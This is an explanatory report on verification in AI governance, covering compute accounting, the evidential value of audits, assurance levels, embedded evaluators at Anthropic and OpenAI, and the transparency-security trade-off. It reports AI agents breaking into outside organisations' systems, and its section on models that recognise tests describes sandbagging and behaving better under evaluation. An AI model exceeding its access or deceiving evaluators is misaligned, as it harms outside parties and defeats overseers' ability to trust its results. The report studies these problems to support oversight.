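# What verification is for in AI governance: building trust, early warning, detecting diverted chips and supporting treaties

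## What verification means and what it is expected to achieve

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, verification means checking a claim or promise about AI with evidence that the party making it does not fully control. That party may be a company that builds AI models, a buyer of the specialised chips that run them, or a state. Most work on verification concerns frontier AI, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

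Verification is needed because outsiders can see little of what AI developers do. Suppose a company announces that it tested its newest model for help with biological weapons before releasing it, or a government promises that nobody on its territory will train a model beyond some agreed size. Outsiders can read the announcement and may notice a large building that draws a lot of electricity, but they cannot see which computations ran inside it or what the tests found. They still have to decide whether to believe the claim, and believing a false one is harmful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even well-meaning developers face competitive pressure to give national-security risks a low priority, and that a state that holds back alone may put itself at a strategic disadvantage. But if outsiders disbelieve every claim, nobody gains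 anything by keeping a promise.

### What counts as verification

Definitions in the literature differ mainly in who checks whom. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification most broadly, as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement, including intelligence operations. Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, restrict the term to checking whether countries' AI systems comply with treaty obligations, and they are thinking mainly of military machines such as drones. The CSET definition is too narrow for how people now use the word, because it excludes an outside auditor's examination of a company's safety claims.

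The verifier is whoever does the checking, such as an auditor, a regulator, another state or an international body. The inspected party is the one whose conduct is being checked. Harack and colleagues call it the "Prover", a useful reminder that the inspected party often wants the check to succeed, because a state that has kept its word benefits only if others can tell.

Under the condition about control, an inspected party's report on its own chips, models or activities is a declaration that still needs to be verified, not a form of verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board applies this point to existing rules in the EU, the US and China, which require developers to report on their own systems. In the Board's view, such reports do not replace external oversight.

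Monitoring means collecting information over time, such as power readings from a data centre. It becomes verification when someone compares that information with a declaration or a rule.

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose a rule requires developers to test whether each frontier model can help with weapons of mass destruction. That test is the evaluation, and verification establishes that the developer ran it, that the reported score is real, and that the tested model is the one later put on the market. Baker and colleagues give a verifier two separate goals, to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as claimed and to confirm the evaluation results. They also caution that verification can prove a model scored below some limit on a risk test without showing whether that limit keeps anyone safe.

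One method of verification is an audit, in which people from an outside institution get access and examine what they find. The UN Board lists three further methods: software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that issues attestations (cryptographically signed statements about itself or what it has run), and protection for employees who can confirm or contradict their employer's claims.

Enforcement begins after a violation is discovered. The nuclear field, the source of many precedents in this literature, keeps it firmly separate from verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which it checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the procedure the IAEA (1985) described, the Director General reports a suspected breach to the Agency's Board of Governors. If the Board is satisfied that there is a case to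 answer, it informs the member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, which choose the response. The Agency can follow the same procedure when it cannot verify that no material is missing, so a state that makes verification impossible can still be reported.

Verification and enforcement may be harder to keep separate with AI. Hardware that reports how a chip is used could perhaps also stop the chip from running. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action through such hardware before it takes effect.

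### Who checks whom

The claims a developer makes to the public or its regulator usually concern safety testing, security and what a model can do. Developers' record justifies some doubt about these claims. According to Baker and colleagues, leading AI companies have in some cases fallen short of commitments to invest in safety, and have published safety frameworks that contain no commitments.

A state that exports AI chips wants to know that they are still with the buyer who ordered them, in the authorised place and being used as authorised. Moving them elsewhere is called diversion. When Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, the United States controlled exports of high-end AI chips to over a dozen countries. Those controls were aimed at military uses but also restricted harmless ones. Baker and colleagues argue that some country-wide bans would become unnecessary if the exporter could verify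 what buyers do with the chips.

States also check each other, either alone, through what arms-control specialists call national technical means, such as satellites, or with the other side's cooperation. Harack and colleagues think national technical means show the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but give no reliable view of the computations themselves. A verifier needs the inspected state's help to check those.

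In practice, these relations overlap. Two governments that agreed to limit the training of AI models would have to check privately owned data centres, so each would be verifying its own industry as well as the other government.

### Why most proposals check computing power

A frontier model comes out of training, in which a very large number of chips adjust the model's internal numbers over a vast quantity of data. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is inference. Both consume computing power, or compute, and specialised AI chips supply most of it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP:

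total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × running time in seconds × share of peak speed achieved

If ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak, they perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier who knows only the type and number of the chips and the dates of the run can still calculate an upper limit, about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by assuming that the chips ran at their peak throughout.

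Verifiers cannot yet rely on examining the model itself, though that would be better. The UN Board explains that interpretability techniques, which are used to understand the inner workings of frontier models, are too weak to verify those workings to another party. The Board therefore focuses on compute and gives five reasons for doing so.

1. Compute is necessary. The amount that frontier training requires had roughly doubled every six months over the decade before the brief.
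2. It is detectable, since large-scale development takes place in big clusters of physical machines.
3. It is excludable. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a supplier can withhold a chip.
4. It is quantifiable, in the way the formula shows.
5. It is concentrated. Few companies have enough compute for frontier work, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

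These properties may not last. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumptions that developers will learn to spread a training run over many distant data centres with little loss, and that better algorithms will draw far more capability from the same compute. If the first assumption holds, verifiers will have to watch small sites as well as large ones, and training runs will be harder to detect. If the second holds, a fixed FLOP limit will allow more dangerous models every year. They argue that AI chips outperform other hardware by so much that anyone building advanced AI will still need them. This supports monitoring chips, but it gives less support to any particular compute threshold.

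Such thresholds are a substitute for restricting dangerous AI development directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* describes direct restriction as the ideal, perhaps through international approval of a developer's documented safety argument, but uses limits on training compute because the science of AI safety is too immature for that approach.

Another weakness is that measuring compute shows how much a party calculated but little about what it calculated. The UN Board concedes that the devices that could be added to existing chips soonest (tamper-detecting power meters and monitors of the traffic between chips) cannot verify the content of a computation. A developer can also avoid checks that depend on the hardware's location by renting capacity in another country.

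The focus on compute gives the verifier a fairly definite task. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* lists two violations to look for, unauthorised training (such as a run above a FLOP threshold) and unauthorised data centres. Baker and colleagues similarly say the verifier has to show that declared uses of compute follow the rules and that no large undeclared use exists, whether inside a known data centre or at an undeclared site. They set the scale at thousands of AI chips over several months, which excludes smaller users.

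### The purposes

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, lists four purposes for verification. Verification can increase trust between developers and others, give early warning of dangerous activity, potentially detect the diversion of high-risk hardware, and lay the groundwork for future international agreements.

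Verification can build trust, give early warning, detect diverted chips and support treaties, and it does each in a different way. It builds trust when repeated checks find nothing wrong. An early warning is useful only if it arrives before the harm. Detecting diversion means tracking the chips themselves, regardless of what anyone computes on them. Verification can also help states reach an agreement before any inspection takes place, because they may turn down an otherwise attractive deal if they cannot check compliance.

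The UN Board's shorter list consists of detecting non-compliance, deterring deliberate violations, and building confidence by letting parties demonstrate their compliance. The largest difference is that Krawec's list omits deterrence. It should be included, because a check that deters a company from smuggling chips is useful even if it never catches anyone. Early warning appears only in Krawec's list, and it does not fit well under the Board's heading of non-compliance because a developer could produce a dangerous model without breaking any rule.

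Paragraph 28 of the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the template for safeguards agreements under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, defines the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". The objective also includes "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". The IAEA defines "timely" and "significant" numerically. Because the objective covers unknown purposes, inspectors need to show only that material has left peaceful use, without the nearly hopeless task of proving that someone is building a bomb with it. A rule on AI chips could likewise treat a missing chip as a finding, without requiring inspectors to establish which model it now trains.

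The IAEA also claims trust as a purpose of verification, although paragraph 28 does not mention it. Its 1985 booklet describes verification as a technical activity with two political purposes, assurance and deterrence. According to the booklet, assurance matters because distrust could itself give a state a motive to seek nuclear weapons, and the IAEA's findings are credible only if its checks are thorough enough to uncover a violation with high probability. Krawec's purposes are therefore more closely connected than a list suggests, because a clean report is no reason for trust if the verifier could not have detected cheating. Deterrence depends on the same ability to detect violations, although the IAEA's current safeguards glossary describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable".

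An article in the IAEA's Bulletin records a complaint within the nuclear field that talk of detection and deterrence had come to overshadow the basic undertaking states give when they accept safeguards.

### Which nuclear tools might carry over

The familiar argument is over whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Krawec makes a more detailed comparison, taking 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess states' nuclear programmes and looking for a counterpart to each in AI, for model development and for compute. For each counterpart, the paper asks how technically complex it would be, whether it would require several states to cooperate, who would be willing to implement it, and whether that could happen within about a year.

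The one with high feasibility is a counterpart to the Open Source Information System, the IAEA's database of public material. The IAEA's system searches the web for keywords about the nuclear fuel cycle, collects new items twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry by hand. An AI version would gather model announcements, research papers, patent filings and hardware shipping information. Krawec rates it highly because independent researchers could build it without permission from any company or government, but acknowledges that its coverage would be incomplete.

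Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, and can report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. AI developers already publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's capabilities, risks and evaluations. They could add incident reports or detailed results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. This requires no new institution, but the companies have to be willing, and Krawec suggests that the threat of legislation may help persuade them.

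Hardware inventories score low. A nuclear facility has to give the IAEA an itemised list of all its nuclear material, with type, quantity and location, which the IAEA compares with what its inspectors find. The equivalent for a data centre would list chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. It would go confidentially to a central authority, which does not exist and would need the power to demand the list.

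These ratings are one researcher's judgement of how easily someone could introduce each tool. They do not measure how many violations each tool would catch, and a ranking on that basis might well be different. A public database depends heavily on what companies choose to announce. A voluntary report is a declaration, which verifies nothing until somebody compares it with independent evidence. The inventory is also a declaration, but inspectors could check it chip by chip. Krawec proposes combining sources so that comparing them can expose a false statement in any one. The IAEA does this when it compares states' reports with its own inspections and with public information.

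As of December 2026, there appears to be no binding international agreement on AI that provides for this kind of verification. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is legally binding, but it exempts national security and commentators fault it for lacking enforcement mechanisms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 political leaders asked UN members in September 2026 to explore an institution that could enable verification, and that neither the United States nor China was among the signatories.

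## How verification builds trust between developers, governments and the public

No treaty yet provides for inspections, so most checking of frontier AI involves only a developer and the outsiders it lets in. Its purpose is to give other people good grounds for believing the developer. The developer makes a claim, for instance that its newest model cannot help a beginner build a biological weapon. Someone produces evidence, such as test results, logs or interviews with staff. An independent party compares the evidence with the claim and publishes a finding. Customers, regulators, competitors and foreign governments then decide whether to revise their opinion of the developer.

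This approach to AI oversight goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues. They wanted developers to make claims that outsiders could test, and proposed ten mechanisms for testing them. Some were institutional, such as third-party audits and rewards for people who find faults, and others relied on software or hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites the paper in its case for external oversight.

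A developer's own claim that it has tested its model should persuade almost no one, because a careless company would say so as readily as a careful one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which careful developers pay for safety work while less careful ones make similar claims at lower cost. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks a developer could do much better commercially if independent and continuing scrutiny backed its claims, because people and states are reluctant to buy what they cannot trust.

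### How far a clean report should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision. It needs three numbers: the chance of a violation as outsiders saw it before the check (p), the detection probability, which is the chance that the check notices a violation (d), and the rate of false alarms, in which the check reports a violation that does not exist (f). Then

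chance of a violation after a clean report = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If 200 of 1,000 developers are breaking a promise, p is 20 per cent. A check with a detection probability of 80 per cent catches 160 of the 200 and clears the other 40. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it wrongly flags 40 of the 800 honest developers and clears 760. Of the 800 clean reports, 40 therefore go to violators, so someone who reads a clean report should lower their estimate of the chance that the developer is breaking the promise from 20 to 5 per cent.

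If the check catches only 30 per cent of violations, 140 violators get a clean report alongside the same 760 honest developers, and the chance that a developer with a clean report is a violator falls only to about 16 per cent. A clean report from such a weak check should reassure readers very little, but it might be worded identically to one from a stronger check, so readers need to know how good the check was to judge the report.

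When a check is weak, a reported violation is stronger evidence than a clean result. The check that catches 30 per cent of violations flags 60 violators and 40 honest developers, so a flagged developer has a 60 per cent chance of being a violator, up from 20 per cent before the check. Outsiders can reasonably take a critical finding seriously even when the auditor saw little, while giving almost no weight to a favourable one from the same auditor.

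Repeating checks helps if they are independent. Two clean reports from the stronger check lower the chance to about 1 per cent, while the weaker check needs about five to lower it to 5 per cent. But if every auditor looks at the same product and the violation is elsewhere in the company, further clean reports add nothing to the first.

The effect of a clean report also depends on how suspicious its reader was beforehand, so evidence that satisfies a customer may not convince a rival government. A rival that initially put the chance of a violation at 60 per cent would still put it at 24 per cent after a clean report from the stronger check, and above 50 per cent after one from the weaker check.

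These figures are illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured the detection probability of an AI audit, so outsiders have to estimate it from what the auditor could see.

### Degrees of access

Outsiders see least when they have only the developer's own system card. The card may describe real tests in detail, but the developer chose the tests and wrote up the results. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that even cards that mention outside evaluators sometimes don't name them and often omit details of their methods.

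Outside testing before release gives an independent party its own results. In September 2026 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR 2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published its test of Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the developer Anthropic. METR had ten business days of access through an API, which lets software send a model questions and receive its answers. It used five tasks, including a version of a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, to judge whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. Nobody paid METR for the work. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. METR warned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the summary does not certify compliance.

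Harack calls this kind of access "black box" because the evaluator can question the model but cannot inspect its training data, algorithms or internal numbers. Most evaluators get no more, and many get only what an ordinary customer gets. Such tests can still be useful. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

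An audit of documents and staff goes further, because it can examine the reasoning behind a claim. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI would automate AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

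METR then got much deeper access to Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it worked with the company's data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

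This access also let METR check a published claim against private evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had to read a private version of Anthropic's August report as well as the public one to reach its judgement, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

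The public, however, could not see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it. METR disclosed this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had secured the right to reveal that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

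Readers of such a report have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR is more impartial and competent enough to notice a problem, but METR has admitted, according to Infobae, that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Confidential testing methods may eventually reduce this reliance.

Evaluators have the deepest access when they are based inside the company, follow training as it happens and can pursue questions that nobody thought of at the start. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this kind of access but have so far delivered only part of it.

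### AVERI's assurance levels

Brundage now works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside auditing of AI developers. In the January 2026 paper, he and his co-authors define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which readers can use to judge how much an audit could have found.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
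|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least some months; partial access to model internals, safety documents, interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable tests; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
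| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; signed hardware records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that the designers of the system had never thought of |

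Each level implies a probability of detecting each type of violation. An AAL-1 audit may have a fair chance of catching an honest mistake but almost none of catching deliberate concealment. A clean AAL-1 report should therefore leave anyone who suspects deceit about as suspicious as before. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify common safety standards.

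They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on computing power. For the two highest levels, feasibility is a bigger obstacle than cost. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that early investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

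They counted METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 comes closer to AAL-2 because of its length, its interviews and its use of internal data. But METR was studying the speed of AI research, and an AAL-2 audit would also cover the company's broader safety practices.

### What developers and governments have put in place

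On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The pledges followed tests in which AI agents from both companies had broken into outside organisations' systems.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Faculty directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money. It acknowledged that the rules on access, reporting and funding were still unsettled.

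Control over publication soon became the main dispute. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic objected that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI told Reuters that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

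Letting a developer approve an evaluator's report damages trust far more than letting it redact secrets. If the developer can block an unfavourable report, outsiders cannot tell whether silence means the evaluator found nothing or the developer suppressed the findings. More than 200 researchers signed an evaluators' public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

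On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme as a pilot, with protocols for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the materials on offer vary by evaluation and include source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. METR will study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the insides of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will publish its findings.

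Apollo has described its terms in the most detail, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens the evidence. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

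Those terms are substantial for a first attempt, but they give assessors less access than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

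The restrictions on conversations matter because staff often know what the documents leave out. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC, in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make it harder for evaluators to learn what staff know.

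The US government has left these arrangements to the companies. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Reuters noted that the accord does not specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, so the company has in effect written the standard it claims to meet.

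State legislators have considered firmer arrangements in Illinois's SB 315 and two California bills from 2025. As introduced, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. Under AB 1405, auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of their misconduct.

### Whether audits have raised trust so far

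There is very little evidence that outside audits increase trust in AI developers. No study seems to have measured what people believed about a frontier developer before and after an audit. The case that audits raise trust rests mostly on reasoning like the calculation above and on experience in other industries.

The closest thing to direct evidence is the reaction to METR's autumn report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report led many people to expect faster AI progress. Their surprise was unexpected to him, since the companies had been making similar statements for some time. This is one blogger's impression, but it suggests that some people who had discounted a developer's word took the same message more seriously from an outsider. The report also made them more worried. Verification makes beliefs more accurate, so an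 honest check of a risky company should lower trust in it.

Audits and certification have a mixed record in other industries. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation. Companies pay for its certification because customers avoid products without it. But audits failed catastrophically in the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, and after the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, distrust spread to other companies. Such distrust can last for years. These examples make it plausible that audits can support trust in AI, but they also show that a failed audit can seriously harm developers that did nothing wrong.

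### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor whom the developer pays, or merely selects, has a reason to be lenient, and suspicion of leniency reduces trust even if the auditor is honest. Suppose outsiders see a one-in-four chance that the auditor running the stronger check described earlier would clear the company whatever the audit found. A clean report then lowers their estimate of the chance of a violation from 20 to about 9 per cent, instead of to 5 per cent.

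Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose a body that would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

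An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on developers if it can work only by invitation. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But according to Reuters, they also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting.

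A legal right of access would address this more directly than any rule about fees. Governments could also do the auditing themselves, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. Their proposal depends on a supervisor with real powers, which the White House Accord does not yet provide for.

### What auditors are not shown

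A developer can mislead an auditor without lying, by choosing what the auditor sees. An audit may find the company's best-known product well controlled while a more dangerous model runs internally with fewer safeguards. The developer may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination, and a public service may be well protected while the model files behind it are not. If the stronger check covered only the places where half of all violations would occur, its overall detection probability would be 40 per cent, and a clean report would lower the chance of a violation to about 14 per cent.

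The Hugging Face investigation shows how an auditor can challenge incomplete data. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. An evaluator limited to a two-day visit would have worked from the incomplete set.

Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing for cases where a company withholds information. If the company lacks adequate justification, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, with a fair procedure for settling disagreements. This removes much of the benefit of hiding evidence, provided the auditor knows the evidence exists. Detecting anything the auditor doesn't know about requires records of how the company used its computing power, or employees who are willing to talk.

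### Models that recognise a test

Unlike financial accounts, an AI model may behave differently while it is being examined. A model that recognises a test may hide a dangerous ability by deliberately performing badly, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Even accurately reported results would then be poor evidence of what the model can do or how it usually behaves. Brundage and colleagues expect deliberate underperformance to become more likely as models improve, so the same test could be less likely to detect a problem in a newer model.

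Their answer is to give evaluators access to the model's internals as well as its replies, so that they can look for signs of this behaviour. Apollo's plan at OpenAI also includes evidence from training and from the model's ordinary use within the company, which is harder for a model to recognise as a test. Neither approach is dependable yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that, even without deception, it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the particular settings of the test.

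### False reassurance

An audit can also do harm if people think it showed more than it did. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, which is that there was no fraud, and the much more limited assurance the auditor promised. The gap may be wider in AI, because few readers can judge what ten days of API access would reveal, and because models change so often that a correct conclusion may be out of date within weeks.

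Weak audits are worse than none only if readers treat every clean report alike. Auditors can partly prevent this by stating the assurance level, the period and the systems covered in the same sentence as the conclusion, and by letting the conclusion lapse when the company changes the model. METR showed this kind of restraint when it warned that its test of Opus 5.5 did not verify compliance. Companies that advertise their audits have less reason to repeat such warnings, so regulators and large customers will probably have to ask for them.

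## How compliance can be shown without giving away secrets

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's evidence as commercially sensitive, and they may well have been. A developer or state that has kept every promise can still have good reason to turn inspectors away, because inspectors learn more than whether it complied. For example, someone who examines a model closely enough to confirm that it is safe may also be able to copy it.

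### The transparency-security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely agree to limit weapons because letting a rival inspect them can itself be dangerous. Arms races are expensive for both sides, so both should prefer a deal. The usual explanation for the lack of deals is fear of secret cheating. They find this incomplete, because a state could let its rival look anywhere, and the rival would then notice any cheating.

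In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be revealing enough to deter cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. If we ignore the discount on future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides a conflict or an arms race, G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the reward a cheater should expect to lose, since the other state withdraws it on discovering the attempt or the finished weapons. τ has to be higher when a cheater stands to gain more.

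The deal must also be safe for the inspected state. If monitoring reveals too much, the monitoring state may do better by exploiting what it has learned, through an attack or an arms build-up of its own, than by keeping the deal. This security requirement puts a ceiling on τ. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if

lowest detection probability that deters cheating ≤ highest detection probability that is safe for the inspected state

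Suppose deterrence requires a 70 per cent chance of detection, but any inspection that achieves more than 50 per cent would expose the inspected state to attack. The two states then cannot make a deal, even though both would gain from one. If a less revealing method raised the safe limit to 80 per cent, they could agree on any chance of detection between 70 and 80 per cent.

In the model, a deal is always possible when monitoring reveals nothing useful to an attacker, however tempting it is to cheat. That result depends on assuming that monitoring costs nothing and never raises a false alarm, and neither is true of the tools that people propose for AI.

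Coe and Vaynman's first historical case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other countries unconvinced that the programmes had ended, and so contributed to the 2003 war. Iraq did, however, plan to resume the programmes once sanctions were lifted.

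The severity of the trade-off depends on what other secrets are "colocated" with the thing inspected, as Coe and Vaynman put it. This varies a great deal in AI.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. The weights are both what a developer needs to keep secret and what an inspector needs to test, so developers rarely hand them over. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights in order to keep test questions private.

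Training methods are easy to steal, because a competent engineer from a rival company can remember a good idea after reading it once. But to check what went into a training run, a verifier needs the code and data or something derived from them.

Disclosing a data centre's location can put it in physical danger. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the trade-off between showing compliance and protecting secrets most acute where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. Inspections add little risk for a commercial data centre whose address is public, but they can expose a secret military one to sabotage or attack. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state whose military runs the relevant sites than for one where civilian firms run them, so the same rule could put one government at much greater risk than another.

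The tools below are meant to raise the safe limit by showing the verifier whether the inspected party kept a rule while revealing as little else as possible.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing runs a program inside a secure enclave, a protected environment where the hardware encrypts everything in memory. The machine's owner can switch the enclave off but cannot read its contents.

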